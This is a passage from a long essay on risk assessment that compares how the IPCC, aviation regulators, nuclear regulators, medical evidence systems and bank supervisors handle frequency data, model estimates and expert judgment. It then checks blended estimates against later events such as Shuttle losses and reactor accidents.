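The definitions come from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which sets out two scales. One of them, the likelihood scale, expresses probabilities in words.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
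| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

"Likely" means a chance of at least about two in three, with no upper limit, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and no percentages. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how well it agrees, and Mastrandrea and colleagues say that nobody should read that level as a probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with very high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%, but if she gives a new law a 50% chance of passing because she knows nothing about it, that estimate deserves very little confidence. IPCC authors must not use "about as likely as not" to express that kind of ignorance.

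Authors may base a likelihood on statistics, model results or expert opinion. Suppose a river has flooded in 14 of the past 20 years, or 14 out of 20 model runs produce a flood next year, or a panel of hydrologists puts the chance at 70%. In each case the authors can write that a flood is likely, and readers can't tell from that sentence whether the estimate came from frequency, a model or judgment.

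The difference should reappear in the body of the report, where authors are supposed to give a "traceable account" of their evidence and how they weighed it. The InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies that reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010, asked authors to indicate whether a probability rested on measurement, expert judgment or model runs. The heads of the IPCC's working groups replied in *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* that authors should assign a probability only when their confidence is high or very high. That sets a minimum standard for the evidence, but someone who reads only the summary still won't learn what kind of evidence it was.

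### When confidence was also a number

The two scales were even harder to tell apart in the Fourth Assessment (2007). In its guidance for that report, the IPCC (2005) had defined high confidence as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and "likely" as a probability above 66%. An author who thought a finding had an 80% chance of being right could have defended either term. Confidence was meant to express expert judgment about whether a model or statement was correct, while likelihood was meant to describe the chance of a well-defined outcome. The IPCC thus came close to having a separate scale for judgment estimates, but it also let authors base a likelihood on expert views.

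The IPCC's working group on physical science mostly used the likelihood scale, and the group on the effects of climate change used both the likelihood and confidence scales. The group on cutting emissions used neither, and described only how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed. In 2010 the IPCC removed the numbers from the confidence scale to stop readers from treating confidence levels as subjective probabilities.

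This did not end the confusion. *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), a study of three later IPCC reports, found that the framework had not changed since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. Part of the confusion comes from the 2010 guidance itself. In one passage, Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve likelihoods for findings with high or very high confidence. In another, they say that authors needn't state the confidence level if it is high, which implies that authors can give a likelihood with lower confidence if they state the level.

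### Three lines of evidence on climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that would follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. A 1979 report put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C but gave no probability. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment gave the same range in 2013 and called it likely.

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) estimates climate sensitivity by combining evidence from physical processes, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. Nobody can estimate it from a reference class, because there are no records of other Earths whose carbon dioxide doubled.

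The estimate from physical processes starts with the roughly 4.0 watts per square metre of extra heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide would trap. The planet then warms until it loses that much more heat to space. Sherwood and colleagues added up six effects that alter how much heat escapes, including changes in clouds, water vapour and ice. They put the total at 1.30 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.44. That total implies a sensitivity of 4.0/1.30, or 3.1°C. The sensitivity would be 2.3°C if the true total were one standard deviation higher, and 4.7°C if it were one lower. This is one reason high values are harder to rule out than low ones.

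The historical record looks closer to plain measurement. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment (2021), uses it to calculate climate sensitivity. Between 1850–1900 and 2006–2019, greenhouse gases and other influences added 2.20 watts per square metre, and the planet warmed by 1.03°C. Of the added heat, 0.59 watts was still going into the oceans and elsewhere, so the warming had offset the other 1.61. The chapter estimates that doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.93 watts, which gives a sensitivity of 1.03 × 3.93/1.61, or 2.5°C.

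But the oceans have so far warmed most in places where warming helps heat escape, and scientists expect this pattern to change. The IPCC had to estimate the effect of that change partly from climate models. One version of this correction raises the central estimate of climate sensitivity from 2.5 to 3.5°C and the top of the 90% range from 4.8 to 13.8°C, but hardly moves the bottom. Sherwood and colleagues concluded that "there is no such thing as a purely observational estimate of climate sensitivity".

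Evidence from ancient climates needs even more interpretation. For a warm period about three million years ago, Sherwood and colleagues used chemical and fossil evidence to estimate that the planet was 3°C warmer than before industrialisation, with carbon dioxide at 375 parts per million instead of 284. Because the effect of carbon dioxide grows with its logarithm, that increase counts as 0.40 of a doubling. They multiplied this by 1.4 for other greenhouse gases, by 1.5 for slow changes such as shrinking ice sheets, and by 1.06 because they defined sensitivity by the first 150 years of warming. The result is 0.89 of a doubling, so the sensitivity is about 3/0.89, or 3.4°C. (Their full calculation peaks at about 3.2°C.) The factor of 1.5 comes from climate models that gave values from 1 to 2. With a factor of 1.25, the answer would be 4.0°C.

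### How much the combination depends on judgment

Sherwood and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to combine three lines of evidence. For each possible value of climate sensitivity, they multiplied the probabilities that each line of evidence gave it. A sensitivity of 1°C gets a very low final probability because it fits badly with all three.

For two estimates with bell-shaped errors, the multiplication works like the actuaries' credibility formula. In one simplified test, the physical processes imply that 1.30 watts escape per degree of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and the historical record implies 1.07, with a standard deviation of 0.55. The first estimate is more precise, so it gets 61% of the weight, and the weighted average is 1.21, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 3.3°C. Evidence from ancient climates then mainly limits the top of the range. In the full calculation,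 sensitivity has a 5% chance of exceeding 6.4°C without this evidence and 4.7°C with it. The final 66% range is 2.6 to 3.9°C.

Multiplying the three lines of evidence together assumes that they don't share an error. Sherwood and colleagues found one that two of them could share, because the physical and historical estimates both depend on how the pattern of ocean warming will develop. When they allowed for this in the simplified test, the 90% range from those two lines widened only from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C.

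The choice of prior mattered more. In their main calculation, Sherwood and colleagues treated all values of each of the six physical effects as equally likely beforehand. When they instead treated all sensitivities up to 20°C as equally likely, the 66% range rose to 2.8–4.5°C. This is the same problem as with the widths and volumes of the factory cubes. The researchers thought the second prior was hard to justify, because it requires the six effects to offset one another for no known physical reason, but they still widened their plausible range to account for it.

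They also used judgment to decide which evidence to leave out. They excluded a sudden warming about 56 million years ago, which seemed to support their other results, because using it meant making an arbitrary guess about how differently the climate behaved then. The 66% range stayed between 2.3 and 4.5°C under all the alternatives they considered reasonable. The whole calculation is a blended estimate, but anyone who disagrees with a prior or distrusts a line of evidence can see roughly how much it affects the result.

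### How the Sixth Assessment chose its range

The IPCC used the same three lines of evidence and added a fourth, called emergent constraints. Researchers look for something measurable, such as warming since the 1970s, that differs between high-sensitivity and low-sensitivity climate models. They use its observed value to estimate the real sensitivity. The chapter gives a separate result for each line of evidence.

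| Line of evidence | Central value (°C) | "Very likely" range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical processes | 3.4 | 2.1–7.7 |
| Historical warming | 2.5–3.5 | above 1.8 |
| Ancient climates | 3.3–3.4 | above 1.5 |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3 | 1.5–5.0 |
| Combined assessment | 3 | 2.0–5.0 |

The authors chose the limits in the last row rather than running a new Bayesian calculation. They set the lower limit at 2°C because several lines of evidence supported it. They took the upper limit of 5°C from the emergent constraints. They had already widened that figure because the method is new and many of the studies reuse the same models. They also noted that the other three lines, combined statistically, gave a similar upper limit.

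Some of the lines of evidence supplied only one limit for the "likely" range, or none. The chapter puts the ends of that range "about halfway" between the best estimate and the limits of the very likely range. With a best estimate of 3°C and very likely limits of 2 and 5°C, the likely range for the sensitivity is 2.5 to 4°C. The rule is reasonable, because on a bell curve the 66% range reaches 58% of the way to the limits of the 90% range. That would give 2.4 and 4.2°C, and the authors were rounding to the nearest half degree. But "likely" here reflects the authors' decision, and no statistical procedure produced the two limits.

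Most of this assessment has high confidence, but the 5°C limit has only medium confidence. A cautious reader might conclude that the chance of exceeding 5°C is greater than 5%. The confidence scale doesn't show how much greater, because it no longer has numbers.

Earlier assessments had also used the sensitivities of climate models as evidence. The Sixth Assessment excluded them because the models had already contributed to all four lines of evidence. The chapter added that models share code and that modellers may adjust or discard a model with an unusual result, so the published models are not a fair sample of the possibilities. It still plotted the models' values beside the assessed ranges for comparison.

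### Sea level in 2100

The Fifth Assessment had treated models differently in its sea-level projections. According to *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, the IPCC took the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its model projections and called it only "likely". In the models, 10% of the probability lay outside that range, while the IPCC's term allows for up to 34%. If the true figure were 34% and the errors followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 1.7 times what the models implied. The two ends of the range came from the models, but the IPCC's authors used judgment to decide how far to trust them. RealClimate called the argument "rather ad-hoc", but the weaker label did make some allowance for whatever the models had left out.

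Most of the omissions concerned ice. Horton and Grandey explain that models simulate well-understood processes very well, such as the expansion of seawater as it warms, but often omit poorly understood ones that could make ice sheets melt much faster. One of these is marine ice-cliff instability, the disputed idea that tall ice cliffs at the edge of the sea could collapse under their own weight and expose new cliffs that collapse in turn.

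In the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC based its likely range for sea-level rise only on processes that its authors could project with at least medium confidence. *AR6 WGI Chapter 09* (2021) gives a rise by 2100, relative to the 1995–2014 average, of 0.38 metres with very low emissions (likely range 0.28 to 0.55 metres) and 0.77 metres with very high emissions (likely range 0.63 to 1.01 metres). In a list of corrections to that chapter, the IPCC changed a caption that had called the output of ice-sheet simulations a "likely range". The new caption refers only to percentiles, since authors have to judge whether a range is likely and cannot read that directly from a simulation's output.

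The IPCC based one set of higher sea-level projections on ice-sheet figures from a structured expert judgment study that Bamber and colleagues published in 2019, and another on simulations that include ice-cliff collapse. It drew these as separate bars beside the medium-confidence projection and the results of a 2020 survey of sea-level experts. It described the spread between the bars as deep uncertainty, which reflects disagreement about how to model the ice. The IPCC warned that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out with very high emissions, but it kept such projections out of the likely range because it had low confidence in them.

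In another chart, the IPCC combined the alternative projections in a p-box, a band that encloses several probability distributions without averaging them. Suppose a model gives a 17% chance of a rise above 1.0 metre, and an expert panel gives a 17% chance of a rise above 1.4 metres. Averaging the two would give a 17% chance of a rise above 1.2 metres, which neither source supports. A p-box would span 1.0 to 1.4 metres at that probability, showing the disagreement. Risk Management Solutions, by contrast, averaged its four hurricane experts' opinions.

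The IPCC did show these estimates side by side, which is one possible sense of "kept apart", but it divided them by how well scientists understand the processes, not by where the numbers came from. The ice-cliff projection is a model estimate, yet it is on the low-confidence side with the expert panel's judgment estimate. The bars also mix sources. Only the ice-sheet contribution changes from one method to another, so a total that uses the panel's figures for ice still depends on models for the expansion of seawater. Deciding which processes deserved medium confidence also took judgment.

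Researchers often classify sea-level studies by method. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* lists the study by Bamber and colleagues under structured expert judgment and four others under a mixture of methods. Horton and Grandey regard models and expert elicitation as complementary, but say that planners have great difficulty with the separate projections. An engineer has to choose one height for a sea wall, even if one projection is for a rise of 1 metre and another is for 2. If the IPCC doesn't combine the projections, the engineer has to decide how much weight to give the higher one, probably with less knowledge of ice sheets than the IPCC's authors.

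The 2010 guidance did not require the IPCC to present sea level this way, and would have let it base a likelihood on the expert panel if it had had enough confidence in the panel. The Sixth Assessment kept the likelihood terms of the Fifth. The IPCC is now preparing its Seventh Assessment but does not appear to have published new guidance on uncertainty for it. Until it does, the IPCC seems free to keep the expert and ice-cliff projections separate in the next sea-level chapter, merge them into the likely range or leave them out.

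## When have rules separated or ranked the three sources?

The IPCC separated its sea-level projections by choice, and most insurers and reactor engineers were also free to blend their sources. The best evidence that risk practice sometimes kept sources apart comes from written rules, some of the strictest of which are in civil aviation.

### A safety target that software doesn't have to meet

US regulations require any system failure that would kill several people on an airliner to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

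The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each type of catastrophic failure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit. The resulting figure therefore combines an accident rate with a rough estimate and an assumption.

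Manufacturers can use fault trees to show that their hardware meets the target, but they treat software differently. The FAA distinguishes failures, such as a pump stopping, from errors, such as a design mistake, which can cause failures. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a planned series of checks meant to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and finished product. The checks have to be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse.

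For software, the checks come from an industry standard called DO-178C, which the FAA describes in separate guidance as containing objectives, activities that meet them, and evidence that they have been met. The FAA never states outright that software can't have a failure probability, and it will consider other ways of showing that an aircraft is safe. But DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the drafters' explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

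### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made the standard argument against measuring such low rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software doesn't wear out, and a program gives a right or wrong answer to each input, so in one sense it has no failure rate. But an aircraft's computer receives unpredictable inputs, so its wrong answers come at unpredictable times, and it makes sense to ask how often they occur.

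Very low failure rates are hard to measure by testing. If a program fails once in a billion hours, a tester running one copy will wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli's example uses a failure rate ten times lower, so the wait is more than a million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, the tester would have seen only one failure, which is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

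Testing would still take too long if programmers tracked how quickly a program improves as they fix it. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98% after programmers removed one bug to 0.08% after they removed six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

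Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose joint failures actually happen once in 100,000 hours because programmers tend to make the same mistakes. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures, and engineers who assumed independence would think the system over 300 times safer than it was. The same problem arose with the control rods in the 1975 reactor study. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

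The argument doesn't cover all software. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the first failure should appear after about 16 months of testing. Butler and Finelli thought even this was optimistic. Flight controls, by contrast, process ten or more inputs a second. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". Not all other industries have drawn the same lesson. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the drafters of IEC 61508, another safety standard, recommend statistical testing of software while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

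Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: accept a weaker target or stop trying to measure reliability by experiment. For software, aviation took the second. The FAA's approach avoids a judgment estimate of the failure rate, but somebody still has to judge that careful development makes software safe enough. A NASA report published by the FAA tried to spell out DO-178C's argument that it does, which the report describes as partly implicit.

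### Other probabilities that the FAA won't use

The FAA also considers it infeasible to put probabilities on errors by pilots and mechanics. Nuclear engineers use fault trees, as the aviation industry does, but for decades they have used Swain and Guttmann's handbook to put probabilities on human errors. The FAA exempts emergency slides and cabin lighting from the probability requirement too, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

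For weather and unusual flight conditions, the FAA publishes probabilities that manufacturers can use without further argument, such as 4 cargo fires in 100 million flights. For some conditions, including air colder than −70°C, it has no accepted data. In those cases, a manufacturer must assume the condition will occur unless valid statistics or service experience support a lower probability, so an engineer's opinion alone isn't enough. This comes close to the first sense of "kept apart", in which each number uses only one source.

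Even these frequencies can differ widely. The FAA lists two figures for how often a flight needs a stall warning, without choosing between them: 1 in 100, from in-service observation, and 4 in a million, from a Dutch research report.

In other respects, the FAA ranks judgment above calculation. It says that numerical analysis should complement engineering judgment, not replace it, and it took much the same view in its 1988 guidance. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail, however low its calculated failure rate. They may ignore a failure only if any experienced person would agree that it wouldn't happen, and they may not use probabilities to decide this. They also may not ignore a failure that experience shows can occur, even if its calculated chance is below one in a billion.

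### Data first at Yucca Mountain

The clearest ranking comes from nuclear waste. The US Department of Energy was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a burial site, and would have to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the waste would stay isolated for thousands of years. In 1989 the NRC's staff complained that the department relied too heavily on expert elicitation as a substitute for data and analysis. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) set out when the staff thought elicitation was appropriate.

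Kotra and colleagues wrote in 1996 that expert judgment "should be distinguished from both measured data or technical calculations" based on accepted science. They said the department should use it only after thoroughly considering the other two and finding them impractical. Their measured data include much more than frequencies, such as the properties of rock, but otherwise their division matches the 2024 one and adds a ranking. It fits the fourth sense of "kept apart", in which analysts admit one source only when the others fail. Kotra and colleagues also thought that expert judgment draws together existing information rather than creating knowledge, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it isn't a separate kind of evidence.

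The ranking was looser in practice. The staff listed four situations in which the department should consider formal elicitation, and only one was that data could not be obtained or analysis was impractical. The others were that the uncertainties were large and affected whether the site complied, that several models fit the data, and that someone had to judge whether a cautious assumption was cautious enough. The department could also consider cost and schedule when deciding whether collecting more data was practical. Sometimes it had a better reason to stop, which was that too much drilling could damage the rock meant to contain the waste.

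Kotra and colleagues didn't object to blended estimates. In one of their examples, a few boreholes provide data on how easily water passes through a layer of rock, but undiscovered features could change that. Each expert therefore gives a probability distribution for the whole layer, which goes into a model of the site.

The staff did want readers to be able to see what went into the combined estimate. They said the department should keep each expert's answer, explain how it combined the answers, and say why it had used judgment instead of collecting data. If the experts still disagreed widely, it should report the main views separately. The staff had good reason to ask for this. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each asked experts about earthquake hazards at dozens of the same reactor sites. The two organizations used essentially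 the same data but got significantly different results, mostly because they combined the experts' answers differently.

None of this was binding. The staff would still review informal judgments if the reasons for them were clear, and a licensing board could give expert opinion whatever weight it thought right.

### Medicine ranks theory low as well

Even earlier, in 1979, the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination ranked the evidence for check-ups and screening, with randomised trials at the top and the opinions of respected authorities at the bottom.

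The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine later put expert opinion without critical appraisal on the lowest of its five levels, along with reasoning from physiology or first principles. A prediction from a theory of how the body works therefore ranked no higher than an opinion. There was good reason to rank such predictions low. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths. A large trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Narayanan and Kapoor give models more weight, but insist that the model be reliable.

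GRADE, a system that many medical guideline panels now use, doesn't treat expert opinion as a category of evidence. Instead, the panel asks what observations the opinion rests on and grades those. But panel members still use judgment to do the grading, and they can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, for example if it might save someone who would otherwise die. The comparison with risk assessment is limited because panels are usually grading evidence about a treatment's effects, not estimating the chance of a rare disaster.

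### When bank regulators required blending

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes standards for national regulators to adopt, took the opposite approach in 2004. Its Basel II rules let a bank use its own model to set its capital for operational risk, which includes losses from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. The capital had to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. Banks needed only five years of their own loss records, or three when they first adopted the method, so the records contained very little information about such a year.

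The Committee therefore required banks to use their own losses, losses at other firms, scenarios based on expert opinion, and factors that reflected their business environment and internal controls. Each bank chose how to weight them but had to justify its choice. The rule doesn't fit any of the four senses of "kept apart", because a bank that relied on one source alone would have broken it.

In December 2017 the Committee replaced these models with a standard formula. It explained that some banks' capital hadn't covered their operational losses, and that losses from misconduct and weak controls had shown how hard operational risk is to model. In 2016 it had complained that the models were too complex and too varied to compare.

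The formula starts from a measure of the bank's income and adjusts the result for its average losses over ten years. For a bank with an income measure of €10 billion and average losses of €98 million a year, the capital requirement is €1.47 billion. If its losses were twice as high, it would have to hold about €1.82 billion, or 24% more. National regulators can switch off the adjustment.

The new formula doesn't use expert scenarios. But the Committee hadn't objected to judgment as such, and the formula itself includes some judgments, such as the decision to multiply average losses by 15. It produces an amount of capital but no new estimate of how likely a bank is to lose that much.

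### Labels instead of limits

Funtowicz and Ravetz's *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990) proposed a notation called NUSAP, which gives a number with its unit, its spread, an assessment of its reliability, and its "pedigree", a description of where it came from. In one version, analysts score the data behind a number 4 for experiments, 3 for historical or field records, 2 for calculations, 1 for an educated guess and 0 for an uneducated one. They score the theory and its acceptance by other researchers separately. An engineer's estimate that one gas leak in ten will ignite would get a data score of 3 if she counted past leaks and 1 if she made an educated guess.

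NUSAP is the clearest case of the third sense of "kept apart", in which analysts publish one number and label its sources. It also ranks the sources, but people may still use a number with a low score.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) separates the three sources less sharply. Its 2018 guidance on uncertainty treats a probability as an expert judgment informed by data, even when the data are good. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 chicken samples are contaminated. A statistician can calculate a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.1% for the true rate. If all the samples came from one season, the assessors might widen the range to 1–5% for the whole year. EFSA would say the wider range better expresses what they know, as long as they explained how they reached it. EFSA also asks for labels, but under its guidance no probability can be called a pure frequency estimate.

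### Did any rule bar judgment from policy?

Doctors had written down a preference for data over opinion by 1979, and the NRC's staff had done so by 1996. But neither they nor EFSA nor the FAA barred judgment-based numbers from policy altogether. The NRC's staff would accept them if data were impractical to collect, medical panels can act on weak evidence, and EFSA thinks that every probability involves judgment. The FAA excludes opinion alone only from certain inputs to a method that manufacturers don't have to use.

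The FAA and the Basel Committee also kept regulating after they had given up on estimating a probability. In aviation, a manufacturer must complete the software checks even though nobody knows how often its software will fail, and it must design for extreme cold if it has no data on those conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of a good estimate as a reason against letting a government restrict people's freedom, whereas in aviation it counts against the company asking for approval.

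## How well have blended estimates matched later events?

Bank regulators accepted blended models of operational risk for more than a decade before abandoning them, so an industry's use of a method doesn't show that it works. A better test is to compare an estimate with what happened afterwards. The hurricane forecast that insurers adopted in 2006 did badly on that test within five years. Estimates for spacecraft and reactors are harder to check because accidents are so rare, but several researchers have tried. Where there have been no accidents, researchers can still check whether different analysts arrive at similar numbers for the same plant.

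### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lower ones. A chance of 1 in 100,000 would mean an expected loss of about one Shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

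The higher figures had some support from flight data. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. He was using judgment to adjust an observed frequency twice. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was necessarily close to 1. They were disputing the reference class, but they had no flight record that could support 1 in 100,000.

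NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and ended the programme in 2011 with 2 losses in 135 missions. The chance of losing two or more was 39% if the risk was 1 in 100 on every flight, and less than one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000. But the flights don't show that 1 in 100 was exactly right, because the chance of exactly two losses is about the same at 1 in 50 (25%) as at 1 in 100 (24%).

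NASA was slow to calculate the shuttle's risk formally. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) wrote that probabilistic methods had gained acceptance there only in recent years, helped by studies NASA needed before it could launch the Galileo probe with plutonium fuel on board. By July 2005 the agency put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. The New York Times (2005) reported that this estimate combined flight experience, computer simulations and expert judgment. The observed rate was then 2 losses in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57. The next 22 flights were all safe, but the chance of that was 80% at a risk of 1 in 100 and 68% at 1 in 57, so it is hardly evidence for either figure.

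NASA's safety office later recalculated the risk of the early flights. According to collectSPACE, a space history site, it found a 1 in 9 chance of disaster on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger. Those figures imply two or three expected losses in the first 25 flights, and about a 25% chance of one or none. The estimate can't count as a successful prediction, because the analysts already knew which faults had turned out to matter. They applied the current risk model and the knowledge gained from 30 years of flights, as the NASA paper *Shuttle Risk Progression* explains.

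If the recalculation is roughly right, even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too optimistic for the early flights. Cross and Vesely offer an explanation in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. Risk models usually describe a mature vehicle, whose builders have already found and fixed many of its faults, but new rockets fail much more often than the models predict. Cross and Vesely propose starting from the launch records of earlier rockets, which means correcting a model estimate with a frequency estimate.

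### How many reactor accidents have there been?

The world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2012, which should be enough to compare the industry's predictions with actual core-damage accidents. Researchers compile their own lists of these accidents because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no full list. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, found little consensus on how to calculate a probability from such a list.

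In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) counted only commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted, and found eight: two at Saint-Laurent in France, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima in Japan after the 2011 tsunami. The book chapter *General Conclusions* lists 11 core melts. Rose and Sweeting (2016) used a stricter list and estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years.

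| What counts as an event | Events | Reactor-years per event |
|---|---|---|
| Core melts, longer list (*General Conclusions*) | 11 | about 1,300 |
| Core damage, each reactor separately (Raju) | 8 | 1,906 |
| Core damage, Fukushima as one event (Raju) | 6 | 2,541 |
| Large release, each reactor separately (Raju) | 5 | 3,049 |
| Large release, Fukushima as one event (Raju) | 3 | 5,082 |

Raju thinks it is wrong to count Fukushima as one accident, because all three reactors contributed operating time to the total. He is right about the average rate per reactor. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they provide less evidence about that rate than three unrelated accidents would, and the lower count is safer for testing a prediction. His list of large releases is also debatable, because it includes Three Mile Island, where the containment building held most of the radioactive material.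 Without Three Mile Island, there are two events, or one per 7,600 reactor-years.

The definition matters even more for smaller accidents. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (Ha-Duong and Journé, 2014) used the international scale of nuclear events, which runs up to 7. For a random five-year period, it estimated a 14% chance of a level 7 accident somewhere in the world, equivalent to one every 33 years. The estimated chance of at least one accident at level 4 or above was 67%, equivalent to one every four or five years.

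Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette measured accidents by their cost in dollars instead, and found 184 events between 1950 and 2014, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*. In an earlier version with 174 events, they estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the campaign group WISE International, quotes their warning of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". The three researchers later changed the 50-year period to between 60 and 150 years.

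### Predicted and observed meltdowns

All the core-damage counts are well above what risk assessments predicted. *General Conclusions* gives the usual predictions as one core melt in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. At 1 in 10,000, the world should have had one or two core melts by the end of 2012, and the chance of six or more was about 1 in 200. Makers of newer reactors claim much lower rates. Raju cites about 1 in 1.4 million for the French EPR, 1 in 2 million for the American AP1000 and 1 in 10 million for a Russian design.

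Raju used Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely it is that the true rate is as low as the makers claim, starting from a prior that treated all rates as equally likely. Counting Fukushima as one event, he put the probability that the EPR figure is right at about 3 in a billion billion. He rightly warns against taking such numbers literally, because the chance that his own model is wrong must be far larger.

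Excluding graphite reactors changes the accident rate too little to vindicate the older predictions. Defenders of new reactors can reasonably object that Chernobyl has little to do with an EPR, and that old designs and different sites don't belong in one reference class. Three of the six accidents, at Saint-Laurent and Chernobyl, happened in graphite reactors, which differ greatly from the water-cooled reactors that most countries now build. If we drop those three and assume that reactors without graphite supplied 10,000 of the reactor-years, the rate is one accident in about 3,300 reactor-years, compared with one in 2,541 when all six are included.

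Raju also tested the idea that reactors have become safer with experience. He let the accident rate fall exponentially, by up to a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors, and the probability that the EPR figure is right rose only to about 1 in 100 billion. But this result depends heavily on the limit of 50. Even with the full improvement, six accidents imply a current rate of around 1 in 32,000, which is still 44 times the EPR's claimed rate. Someone who believes that a new design is a thousand times safer would reject that limit. Rose and Sweeting looked for evidence of learning in the accident record and found little or none, depending on which list of accidents they used.

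The makers' figure is a model estimate with almost no operating record behind it, from a method whose earlier estimates were too low. The worldwide record doesn't refute it, because the design has hardly run. Raju adds that the suppliers don't seem to trust these figures themselves. Indian law capped compensation for an accident at about 25 billion rupees. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 10 million a year, the expected cost of covering the full amount would be 2,500 rupees a year per reactor, yet suppliers refused to build without protection from liability. Raju considers it possible that they feared a future government would ignore the cap.

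### Rival studies of the same gas terminals

In 1974 a Californian company applied to build terminals for liquefied natural gas, which is cooled to about −160°C for shipping. There were too few accidents at such terminals to count, but several teams assessed the same sites. *The Role of Risk Assessment in a Political Decision Process* (Lathrop and Linnerooth, 1981) compares three studies of a proposed terminal at the port of Oxnard. The company's consultants called the risk "extremely low" and put the yearly chance of the worst possible accident, which would kill 113,000 people, at one in a 57-digit number. Staff at the Federal Power Commission, which had to approve the site, called the risk negligible. The city's consultants calculated 5.74 expected deaths a year, 380 times the figure from the company's consultants.

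That ratio exaggerates how much the experts disagreed, because the city's consultants had deliberately combined the most pessimistic numbers from the other two studies and a Coast Guard study. But those studies already differed widely. The Commission's staff had used a probability of ship collisions more than 5,600 times higher than the company's. They still found the risk negligible, because they assumed that any accident would happen at least 6,000 feet from shore and that the gas cloud wouldn't travel that far. Lathrop (1980), in *The Role of Risk Assessment in Facility Siting*, reports that other analysts' predictions of the greatest distance a cloud could travel ranged from 1 to 50 miles. The two studies that agreed about Oxnard therefore did so for very different reasons.

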